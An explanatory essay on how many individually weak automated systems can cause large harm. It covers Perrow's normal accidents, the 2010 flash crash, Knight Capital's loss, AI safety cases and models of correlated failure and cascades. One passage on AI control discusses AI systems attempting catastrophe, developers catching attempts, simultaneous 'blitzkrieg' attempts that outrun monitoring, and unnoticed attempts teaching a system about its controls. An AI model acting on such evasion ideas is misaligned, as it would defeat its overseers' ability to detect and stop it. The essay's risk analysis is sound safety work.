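# Catastrophic outcomes from mass deployment and tight coupling of individually weak automated systems

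## What are aggregate hazards, and what does a capability ceiling claim?

An aggregate hazard is a possible harm that depends on the number, similarity or connection of automated systems, not on the skill of any one of them. For example, suppose a program controls a domestic water heater by a single fixed rule, switching it on when the cheap night tariff begins at 1 a.m. In one house, the heater draws three kilowatts. If a million houses run the same program, their heaters add three gigawatts of demand to the grid in the same second, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Each copy of the program is as simple as it would be in a single house, has no plan or information about the grid, and works exactly as its maker intended.

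An individually weak system is an automated system that, acting alone, lacks the skill to plan or carry out a large-scale harm. The heater program is one, and so is a language model that drafts competent letters but could not plan a bank fraud. "Weak" refers only to skill. Such a system may be reliable, and it may control a great deal of money or machinery, because an owner can easily connect a three-line rule to a bank account or a pumping station. A system's authority is what it may do without approval, such as spend, trade, publish or switch equipment. A system can have little skill and a lot of authority, as when a crude trading rule controls a large sum of money. The reverse is also possible, since a chess program is highly skilled but can only move pieces on a board.

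How much damage a given authority allows depends heavily on the time to stop, which is the time from the first harmful action until someone or something halts the systems. A program that sends ten mistaken $50 payments every second costs its owner $30,000 if it is halted after a minute, and the same program costs $1.8 million if it is halted after an hour.

Weak systems can add up to a large harm by four routes:

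- Repetition: a billing program overcharges each customer by two dollars, and the company has ten million customers.
- Common-cause failure, the failure of many units at once from one shared fault: a supermarket chain sends a faulty update to all its tills overnight, and in the morning none of them starts.
- Cascade, a chain in which each failure makes further failures more likely: one program sells shares because the price has fallen, its sale pushes the price lower, and the lower price sets off the next program.
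- Feedback between systems and people: a video site recommends whatever its visitors watch most, visitors watch what the site recommends, and producers make more of the same.

Repetition requires no link between the systems, and the errors may occur years apart. A common-cause failure requires similar units, while a cascade requires connected ones. Feedback requires people who change their behaviour in response to the machines. In practice the routes overlap. The heaters come on together because they share a rule, but if the surge trips one power station and the shortfall trips the next, the harm from then on is a cascade.

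### Perrow's normal accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of how small failures grow into large accidents. He wanted to explain how a plant full of safeguards could come so close to disaster. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued 1999), he traced the cause to two properties of the system as a whole.

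Perrow identified two properties of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the tendency of separate failures to interact in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't at first understand. Tight coupling means that parts are connected so directly and quickly that a failure in one reaches others before anyone can step in. In a tightly coupled process, steps can't be delayed or reordered, and only one method reaches the goal. Supplies and staff have little slack, and any buffers or substitutes must be designed in. In a loosely coupled process, people can delay steps, reorder them and improvise.

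A system can have either property without the other. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives a dam and a university as examples. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when a part gives way everyone can see what is happening, though nobody may be able to prevent it. A university has many unexpected interactions but is loosely coupled. A colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision, so problems seldom spread. Perrow classed nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and space missions as strong in both properties.

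Three Mile Island was his model case, and a *Book Review* written for an Ohio University course describes the sequence of failures. About a cup of water probably leaked from a seal and caused a false control signal, which stopped two pumps in the secondary cooling system. Emergency pumps started, but they were pumping against valves left shut after maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag covered one of the two lights that could have alerted the operators. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought the valve had closed. All four failures occurred within the first thirteen seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and a third of the coolant escaped.

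Perrow noted that three of those four failures had happened before and that the staff could easily have handled any of them alone. Together they produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the core melted. All of it might have melted if someone had not arrived about two hours into the accident and seen the problem afresh.

He generalized from this, arguing that parts will fail because nothing people design and run is perfect. Engineers therefore add backups and alarms, which deal with failures one at a time. In an interactively complex system, however, two or more small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that defeats these safeguards. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads while the operators are still working out what it is. More safeguards may not help, since each adds parts that can interact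 with the rest. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives an example from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

The word "normal" in Perrow's title misleads many readers. He did not mean frequent. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote in *Normal Accidents*; he meant that such accidents follow from the kind of system it is, however seldom they come. Catastrophes he thought rarer still, because so many circumstances have to coincide. The gas leak at Bhopal in India killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. By the American government's count, Perrow reported, plants in the United States had had 17 releases with the potential of Bhopal in 20 years, and each time some other condition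 was missing, such as the wind direction or a sleeping population nearby. (Bhopal itself he put down to plain and avoidable mistakes, not to a system accident.)

If a system could do great enough harm, he wanted society to abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it so that its parts interact less and failures cannot spread. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), he still held that some complex systems are too dangerous to exist, however much effort people put into running them.

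Perrow counted global financial markets and software failures among the newer candidates for his list, and common-mode connections and feedback loops among the signs of a complex system. His theory therefore covers much of the range of aggregate hazards, and it fits cascades best. But an aggregate hazard can also be serious in a system he would have called simple. The overcharging billing program needs neither complexity nor tight coupling to do harm, because it has a single fault that anyone who looks can understand, and no customer's loss causes another's. In his terms, the failure of the supermarket tills would also be an ordinary component failure, repeated across many copies of the component.

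### The reply from high-reliability research

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, took up the opposite question of why some dangerous operations hardly ever go wrong. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the group began with Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and herself, and that the organisational psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, power grid management and firefighting teams, and called the successful cases high-reliability organisations.

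According to the Berkeley researchers, these organisations shared a set of habits. The staff thought constantly about failure, distrusted simple explanations, kept close watch on day-to-day operations, prepared to recover from surprises, and deferred to whoever had the relevant experience. On a carrier, for example, the lowest-ranking seaman can abort a landing. Tight coupling calls for fast, central command and complexity calls for discretion on the spot, and Perrow thought it nearly impossible for one organisation to supply both. The Berkeley researchers believed they had watched organisations do it. If they were right, accidents in complex systems depend on how people run those systems and are not inevitable.

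*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), a paper by safety engineers, criticizes both sides of this debate. It points out that Perrow's chart of industries is a poor guide to their accident rates. Nuclear weapons are among the most complex and tightly coupled systems on the chart, yet none had detonated by accident in more than sixty years. Airliners are very safe, while mining, which Perrow ranked low, has always been dangerous. Perrow had conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred the coupling of some systems from their accident records, which would make the argument circular.

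The high-reliability cases fared no better, because they turn out to be loosely coupled. In the engineers' view, air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors that barely interact and keep aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. The seaman's power to abort a landing works because doing so almost always leaves the aircraft safe over an empty sea, whereas a pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may meet another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Dulac and colleagues added that La Porte had described his organisations as knowing almost everything technical about their work, and a system understood that well is not interactively complex by Perrow's definition. The cases seem to support Perrow more than they refute him. The high-reliability researchers also chose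 organisations for their good records, so they could not tell whether the habits they found there had produced those records.

The engineers' criticism seems to me to refute Perrow's fatalism, but his two properties, coupling and complexity, remain sound. Both belong to particular designs, and designers can choose less of each, usually by giving up some efficiency. Protection also doesn't always require a complete list of causes; shipbuilders provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. The high-reliability findings apply to automated systems only where staff have time to act and a safe state to fall back on. Shutting down may not be safe, since switching off a million water heaters in the same second would disturb the grid about as much as switching them on.

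### What a ceiling on one model claims

Leveson and colleagues also argue that accidents can happen even when no component has failed, which matters more for AI than the dispute over which industries are dangerous. They conclude that safety is "a system property, not a component property". When the Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs during its descent in 1999, the movement produced a burst of spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The onboard software treated the signals as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The lander crashed even though its legs, software and engines had all met their requirements.

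Much of the evidence that developers offer for an AI model's safety is about one component of a larger system. A capability ceiling is a tested upper limit on what a single model can do, used as a reason to think the model is safe. For example, testers might give a model the tasks that someone would have to master to build a biological weapon, train it further on those tasks, and find that it still fails. If the testing was thorough, the developer can say that the model lacks the skill needed to cause that harm.

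Such a result usually forms part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports that six British industries use them, and adapts the method to advanced AI. In its version, a developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period stays below some threshold, for example 0.1 per cent. It defines a catastrophe as devastation on the order of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. It also repeats Leveson's warning that safety arguments often leave out important threats and that the people who assess them may not notice the gap.

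In a safety case, the inability argument is the claim that a system could not cause the harm even if it, or its user, tried. This is the most demanding use of a capability ceiling because it is meant to hold without any outside restraint, even for a model on unmonitored servers with ample computing power. Clymer and colleagues describe other arguments for developers who cannot honestly claim inability, such as that monitoring would prevent the harm or that the model reliably behaves as intended.

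Their safety case covers everything the developer deploys together, not just a single model. In their example, this includes OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4 and the people who review flagged outputs. The developer assesses what each part could do unilaterally, then separately assesses what the parts could bring about by interacting. A capability ceiling is clearly relevant to the first assessment, but how far it applies to the second is much less clear. The central question is whether a limit on what each model can do also limits what many of them can do together.

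A capability ceiling might also limit aggregate hazards. A group of systems may lack any skill that all its members lack, and people are slow to give a program control of money or machinery if they know it is inept. But the water heater can contribute to an aggregate hazard even though no test for dangerous capabilities would flag it.

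## What part did simple trading programs play in the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital's loss?

On 6 May 2010, the trading programs of many firms reacted to one another in a cascade, and American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in a few minutes before recovering. On 1 August 2012, a single broker, Knight Capital, lost over $460 million because one of its servers ran code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. The server repeated the same fault millions of times in about 45 minutes.

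### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agencies that regulate futures and shares. Prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis, and by mid-afternoon buyers were growing scarce. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and was then worth a little over $50,000. Share traders watch the E-Mini closely, so a fall in its price soon lowers the share prices of companies in the index.

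At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The press identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to the blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). The company owned shares and wanted protection against a further fall, since a seller of futures gains when the index drops. It used a program whose only rule was to sell, each minute, 9 per cent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the minute before. The rule set no minimum price or duration for the sale.

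Traders often sell a large order at a rate tied to trading volume. Heavy trading normally means plenty of buyers, so selling a small share of the volume should not move the price much. But volume is a poor guide when traders are passing the same contracts back and forth, because trading is then heavy even though hardly anyone wants to keep what they buy.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and hold few contracts at any moment, were among the first buyers that afternoon. According to the economist Kyle's 2014 slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, these firms slowed the fall by buying during the first minutes, then made it worse by selling what they had bought. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded about 140,000 contracts, a third of the total volume. With few other buyers left, they were soon trading largely with one another. The staff report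 found that in 14 seconds just after 2:45 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The staff called this "hot potato" trading.

The fund company's program sold in proportion to trading volume, which rose each time a contract changed hands. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, and the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders pass each of those 900 around ten times, they add 9,000 trades to the usual 10,000, and a minute later the program sells 1,710. The program's rule did not take price into account, whereas a human seller would probably have hesitated as the price dropped.

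How much the loop sped up the sale can be roughly estimated from published figures. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that the seller finished at around 2:51 and accounted for 9 per cent of the volume on average. If 75,000 contracts were 9 per cent, the market traded about 830,000 in the 19 minutes of the sale, or 44,000 a minute. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, found that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. At that earlier level, about 5,500 contracts a minute, the program would have sold about 500 a minute and taken about two and a half hours. The same company had previously made a sale of this size using methods that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

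Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between linked markets, spread the fall from futures to shares. They bought the cheap E-Mini contracts and at the same time sold either shares in the index or SPY, a fund that tracks it. This gave the fund company more buyers for its contracts, but it also pushed down the price of everything the arbitrageurs sold. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, thought these links were a major lesson of the day. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) describes how disruption in one market became widespread within minutes.

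By 2:45:28 the E-Mini had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. Buyers' standing orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when the next trades would trigger enough stop-loss orders (standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a chosen level) to push the price outside a set range. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. The fund company's program sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall and the other 40,000 as the market recovered.

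The pause covered only the E-Mini, and some individual shares and funds kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. The declines triggered stop-loss orders, which became orders to sell at any price, and many buyers had withdrawn. Some of the remaining offers to buy were "stub quotes", which dealers post at prices far from the market, such as one cent, to meet a formal duty to quote. When no better offers were available, programs matched sellers with these quotes. About 14 per cent of securities fell at least 10 per cent below their 2:40 price, and a few traded at one cent.

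Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges later cancelled them. About 70 per cent of the securities that fell this far were exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares but hold many companies at once. SEC (2010) slides report 7.1 million share trades in those 20 minutes, worth $56.7 billion, so about 0.3 per cent of trades were cancelled. By 3:08 most prices were close to their levels before the fall. The S&P 500 ended the day down about 3.3 per cent, after falling as much as 8.6 per cent.

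Differences between exchanges' safeguards may also have made the crash worse. When the price of a share on the New York Stock Exchange moves too far, the exchange slows trading in it so that more buyers can arrive. Other exchanges kept trading the same shares at full speed. Some people told the regulators' staff that the slowdown sent orders to venues with even fewer buyers, which deepened the fall. Others thought it had drawn in buyers and helped. In May 2010 the staff left the question open. They also found no evidence of a typing error or hacking, which many people had at first thought likely.

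### Who or what caused it?

Waddell & Reed denied that its sale had disrupted the market. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported the firm's reply that its trades made up about 1 per cent of the day's volume and that the E-Mini had rallied while it was selling. Daily volume is the wrong comparison, because the sale's effect depended on how many contracts buyers would take in those few minutes, and at 2:45 they would take very few. The second point is stronger, because the program followed the same rule before and after the pause, but prices fell before it and rose afterwards. The order could do so much damage only because the market was thin when it arrived.

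Kirilenko and colleagues had unusually good data, which identified the account behind every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When only a few contracts remain at the best available price, a fast program buys or sells them before slower traders can, then posts new offers at the next price. On a calm day, this only makes price changes happen slightly sooner. On 6 May most of the pressure was to sell, so the same behavior used up the remaining buyers faster.

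In the 2017 *Journal of Finance* version of their paper, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues report that the fast traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Kyle adds that these traders' holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash. If so, the programs traded on 6 May as they had on the three days before, without malfunctioning or changing strategy, but in a market where that trading had become harmful.

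The agreement between this research and the staff report is weaker support than it looks, because the staff based their account of the trigger partly on an early version of the same paper, and all four of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The CFTC later closed academic access to the data, which prevented the economists from directly measuring how much fast trading costs the slower firms that stand ready to buy and sell.

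The loop depended on both the fund company's order and the hot-potato trading among fast firms, although Themis Trading, a brokerage critical of high-frequency firms, blamed the trading and not the order. The trading accelerated the sale only because the order followed the 9 per cent rule, and the rule would have spread the sale over hours if the firms had not traded so frantically. Neither the fund company nor any single trading firm could see the whole loop from its own records.

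In *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (2011), David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued that the crash originated earlier in the day, in orders that had been growing "toxic" for hours. Market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, were increasingly trading with people who knew more than they did, and were losing money. A market maker who keeps losing will eventually withdraw. They estimated toxicity from the imbalance between buying and selling, and reported that it was exceptionally high before the crash. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They found that the measure peaked only after the crash and mostly reflected trading volume. Buyers did withdraw that afternoon, but it is doubtful that this measure gave advance warning.

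In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argue that arbitrage, which links the E-Mini to the share market, broke down. Arbitrage lets a large sale of futures reach buyers in both markets. Without it, the seller has only the buyers in the futures market, and the price must fall further to attract them. This seems to contradict Chilton, who thought that the links between markets had spread the damage. Both could be right, because the links could have carried the fall into shares at first and then failed when the seller most needed buyers from outside the futures market.

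In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He used a program that placed large orders to sell E-Mini contracts slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price came near, so that they would almost never be filled. He was spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders, in this case into expecting heavy selling. On 6 May 2010 the program ran for more than two hours, until about 2:40 p.m., and its orders at times made up a fifth or more of all the sell orders on display. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

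His guilty plea establishes that he manipulated the market, but not how much he contributed to the crash. He had switched the program off several minutes before prices reached their lowest point, and he used similar methods on many other days without a crash. His fake orders may have made an already thin market thinner by helping to scare off buyers before the large sale began, but the later stages of the crash still depended on the fund company's rule and the fast traders' reactions.

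Researchers cannot rerun the afternoon without one of these participants, so they cannot assign each a share of the blame. Chilton's judgment that there was "no one culprit" fits the evidence better than any single-cause account. The permanent damage was small. Investors who sold at the bottom lost money unless the exchanges cancelled their trades, but Kirilenko and colleagues thought such events probably have little effect on how well markets allocate money and risk.

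### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order to which Knight agreed without admitting or denying the findings, traces its failure to its router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. An order to buy 1,000 shares, for example, might go out as ten orders for 100. The router did not have to judge whether a purchase was wise, but it did have to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled.

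Years earlier, the router had included a function called Power Peg. It counted the shares it had bought or sold for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to an earlier stage of the router, and nobody retested Power Peg afterwards. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything activated it.

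In the summer of 2012 Knight prepared for a new scheme for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote new code for the router and switched it on with a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg when they added the new code, so that the flag would have only one effect. Starting on 27 July, technicians installed the new code in stages on Knight's eight servers, but one technician missed the eighth. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

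Keeping the old code, moving the counter, reusing the flag or missing a server would probably have done no harm alone. Together they let an ordinary customer order start an endless series of trades. The failure began with a combination of faults, like the accidents that Perrow studied, but the damage then grew simply because the trades kept repeating.

Knight had a chance to catch the mistake before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth switched on Power Peg and sent orders to the exchanges without counting the ones already filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders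 were complete, but it could not send that information to the router.

Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up in an account with a $2 million limit. No program stopped trading when the account exceeded the limit, and the monitoring screen did not display it. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

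Knight's technicians then tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made things worse because those servers still had Power Peg on them, and new orders carrying the flag now activated it there too. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

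In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unintended shareholdings in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in another 74 companies that it did not own and would have to buy back. These positions totaled more than 3,000 times the account's limit.

Knight lost $460 million, or about $10.2 million for each minute of trading ($170,000 a second). Each of the 212 orders cost the firm an average of $2.2 million. These figures are averages because Knight learned the final loss only when it disposed of the positions. Stopping sooner would have greatly reduced the loss. At the average rate, a halt after one minute would have limited it to about $10 million, not far above the $7.5 million Knight lost in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly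 used test data to quote prices.

After the 2011 loss, Knight fixed the system that caused it but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC found that this broke a rule, already in force, requiring brokers to control the risks of automated market access. The SEC believed a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight also had no adequate control for comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

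Knight's trades also gave some investors worse prices than they would otherwise have received, and others better ones. In 37 of the stocks, those trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10 per cent. Knight's router would have kept sending orders however other firms' programs reacted, whereas the flash crash depended on such reactions. Those programs supplied the other side of Knight's trades, and Knight itself bore most of the loss.

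### What a capability test would have shown

A test of the fund company's selling program would have shown that it could do little more than sell contracts at a set share of volume. It could not plan, deceive or predict a price. Running it on recorded data from an earlier day would not have revealed the feedback loop, because the recorded volume would have stayed the same however much the program sold. To see the loop, testers would have needed a simulated market that included other firms' programs, which those firms keep secret.

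A more capable version of this program might even have been safer. The same company's earlier, slower sale took account of price and time, and a program that could detect hot-potato trading could have slowed down when volume surged. A limit on the program's capabilities would have allowed both improvements without requiring them.

The high-frequency programs would have scored far higher, at least on tests of speed and short-term trading. That skill contributed to the crash, because slower programs could not have passed so many contracts around in a few seconds. A limit on trading speed might have weakened the loop, but a test for dangerous capabilities would not have flagged these programs. Sarao's program would also have looked harmless on such a test, because it simply placed and moved the orders he used to deceive other traders.

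In 2005, Power Peg lost the ability to stop sending orders once an order was filled. A test of its maximum capability would have rated it no higher after that, and perhaps lower, even though it had become dangerous. An ordinary software test would have exposed the fault, however. The SEC noted that retesting the code in 2005 could have revealed that the counter no longer worked. Knight could have found its problem by examining its own router, but no firm involved in the flash crash could have found the loop by testing only its own program.

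## Why can many weak systems do more harm than any one of them could?

A group of weak systems can do more harm than any one member because the total harm depends partly on properties of the group, such as how many systems act and how often they fail together. Four small models make this precise, one each for repetition, correlated failure, cascades and speed. Their numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real system.

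### Repetition

Suppose an automated system has a chance p of making a harmful mistake in any one action, and that mistakes are independent of each other. The chance of completing n actions without a mistake is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, that chance is 0.1 per cent for a thousand actions, 63 per cent for a million and 99.995 per cent for ten million. The expected number of mistakes is n × p, or ten in ten million actions. These results are the same whether one system performs all ten million actions or ten million systems perform one each.

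Ordinary testing cannot rule out a small probability, p, of a mistake on each action. Testers who run 10,000 trials without a failure can say with 95 per cent confidence only that p is below about 3 in 10,000. If p were that high, ten million actions would produce about 3,000 mistakes.

Clymer and colleagues call the formula naive when the failures are attempts by AI systems to cause a catastrophe, because developers would react to failed attempts. They consider a strict policy under which a developer withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one competent attempt. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If s is the chance that an attempt succeeds and c is the chance that the developer catches it, the risk once attempts begin is s/(s + c). With s at 1 per cent and c at 50 per cent, the risk is about 2 per cent, no matter how many attempts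 the systems would otherwise have made. If nobody reacted, a hundred attempts would carry a risk of 63 per cent.

This is a good objection when failures are visible and come one at a time, but it does not hold if nobody notices them. When the developer catches only one attempt in a thousand, the risk in the same example is 91 per cent. The objection also fails if the attempts all come at once, since a hundred simultaneous attempts bring the risk back to 63 per cent before anyone can respond. Clymer and colleagues call this danger "blitzkrieg" and treat it separately. They add that a system whose attempt goes unnoticed may learn something about the controls and do better next time.

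Individually weak systems rarely attempt anything on purpose, but the same reasoning applies to their faults. If an operator has a one in a thousand chance of noticing each wrong charge, a billing program will make about a thousand wrong charges, on average, before the operator repairs it.

### Correlated failure

When systems fail independently, the total number of failures is fairly predictable. If 10,000 systems each have a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, an average of ten fail per day, with a standard deviation of about three. An operator with enough spare capacity to cover 30 failures would almost never run short.

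Correlated failures tend to happen together because the systems share a design, an input or a trigger. Let r be the correlation between any two systems' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the number failing among N systems is then

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

The variance formula comes from adding p(1 − p) for each system and r × p(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) does the same for repeated answers from a language model. When r is only 0.01, the bracket is about 101, and the standard deviation rises from 3 to 32 while the average stays at ten.

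Such a small correlation has a large effect because 10,000 systems form almost 50 million pairs. The correlation would be very hard to find by testing two systems side by side, because any given pair would fail on the same day only about once in 250 years, compared with once in 2,700 years if their failures were independent.

The effective number of independent systems is the number of fully independent systems whose average would vary as much as that of the correlated population. The average of N correlated systems has variance p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]/N, and the average of M independent ones has variance p(1 − p)/M. Setting the two equal gives

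M = N/[1 + (N − 1)r].

For the 10,000 systems, M is 99. As N grows, M approaches 1/r, so even a billion such systems would vary as much as 100 independent ones. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) notes that r can be the average correlation across pairs, but the systems must have equal variances.

When r is high, adding systems barely raises their effective number. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that one language model repeated its errors so consistently that increasing the number of ratings from ten to twenty raised their effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123. Different models' errors can also overlap heavily. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate that a panel of nine AI judges is worth about two independent ones.

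*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance of the average into a part that shrinks as N grows and a floor that does not. In the example here, the floor keeps the standard deviation of the share failing at 0.32 per cent or more, about three times the average share. With a million systems, 1,000 would fail on an average day, with a standard deviation of about 3,200, compared with 32 if the systems failed independently. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, proves a similar result for AI agents built on one model: running more agents does not diversify away a firm's risk from a fault in that model. The paper's numbers are also illustrative, and the researchers regard estimating real ones as the main unsolved problem.

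Correlation between failures increases the expected harm when a thousand simultaneous failures are worse than a thousand separate ones, usually because they exhaust a reserve such as spare generating capacity, repair crews or an insurer's capital. If harm is simply proportional to the number of failures, as with small overcharges, correlation does not change the long-run total. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, lists dependence on a few model providers among the ways that losses can accumulate across many customers. It also notes that each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, which should lower the correlation between failures.

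The effective number also says little about the worst day. Consider two populations of 10,000 systems, both with p at 0.001 and r at 0.01:

- In a population of the kind that *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes, all the systems copy a single outcome on 1 per cent of days and behave independently on the rest. On one day in 100,000, all 10,000 fail at once.
- In a population with occasional bad days, no system fails on ten days out of eleven. On the eleventh, each has a 1.1 per cent chance of failing, so about 110 fail and almost never more than 150.

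Both populations average ten failures a day with a standard deviation of 32, and both have an effective number of 99, but only one of them ever fails completely. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical paper on groups of language models, proves that pairwise correlation sets only an upper limit on the chance that most of a large population fails together. With these values of p and r, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 25,000 a day. To narrow the range, an analyst has to know what the systems share, such as a supplier that can update all of them overnight.

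### Cascades

In a cascade, each failure helps to cause the next, whereas correlated systems can fail together without affecting one another. If each failure directly causes R further failures on average, a single initial failure leads to R more, then R², and so on. The expected total is 1 + R + R² + …, or 1/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1. This total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. An increase from 0.9 to 0.99 might be too small to measure in practice, but it multiplies the expected number of failures by ten.

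The 2010 flash crash shows how R can arise. The selling program followed a 9 per cent rule, so if fast traders traded each contract it sold ten times among themselves, it would sell another 0.9 of a contract, and R would be 0.9. At twelve times, R would be 1.08.

When R is exactly 1, each generation of failures is on average as large as the one before, and the formula gives no finite total. When R is above 1, the generations grow, though a chain can still die out early by chance. If the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for independent chance events, a chain with R at 1.1 dies out 82 per cent of the time. Otherwise it grows until it begins to run out of systems. The number of systems therefore largely determines the harm once R is above 1, but hardly matters while R is well below 1. Nagaraj and Lee find the same threshold for a compromise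 that spreads among AI agents through shared tools or passwords.

R is harder to work out when a system responds to several neighbours together. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, modelled units that change state once a set fraction of their neighbours have changed. His examples included fashions, new technologies and power failures. If the threshold for failure is 18 per cent, a unit with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does (20 per cent), but a unit with six does not (17 per cent). Watts called a unit "vulnerable" if the failure of one neighbour is enough to make it fail. A small shock can spread across a very large network only if enough vulnerable units are connected to one another.

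R is the average number of further units exposed when a failure reaches a neighbour along a random link. If the neighbour is vulnerable and has k links, it fails and exposes the k − 1 units on its other links. If it is not vulnerable, the chain stops there. A random link is more likely to lead to a unit with many links, so each unit counts in proportion to k. If q(k) is the share of units with k links, v(k) the chance that such a unit is vulnerable and z the average number of links per unit, then R is the sum of k(k − 1)v(k)q(k) over all k, divided by z. The tutorial *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) derives the same condition, that large cascades become possible when R exceeds 1.

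With random links and a threshold of 18 per cent, R is about 1.9 when units have three neighbours on average, but only 0.34 when they have eight. Adding links at first gives a cascade more routes, but beyond a certain point it protects units, because one failed neighbour is too small a share of a unit's neighbours to make it fail.

The risk of a large cascade is hardest to see in networks just below the upper limit on links. In one such network that Watts simulated, only one of 1,000 random shocks set off a large cascade, but it spread to nearly the whole network. Until then, the network would have looked very stable. Once a cascade has spread through the vulnerable units, each of the others has several failed neighbours and fails too. A long record of small, contained failures is therefore weak evidence that a large one will not happen.

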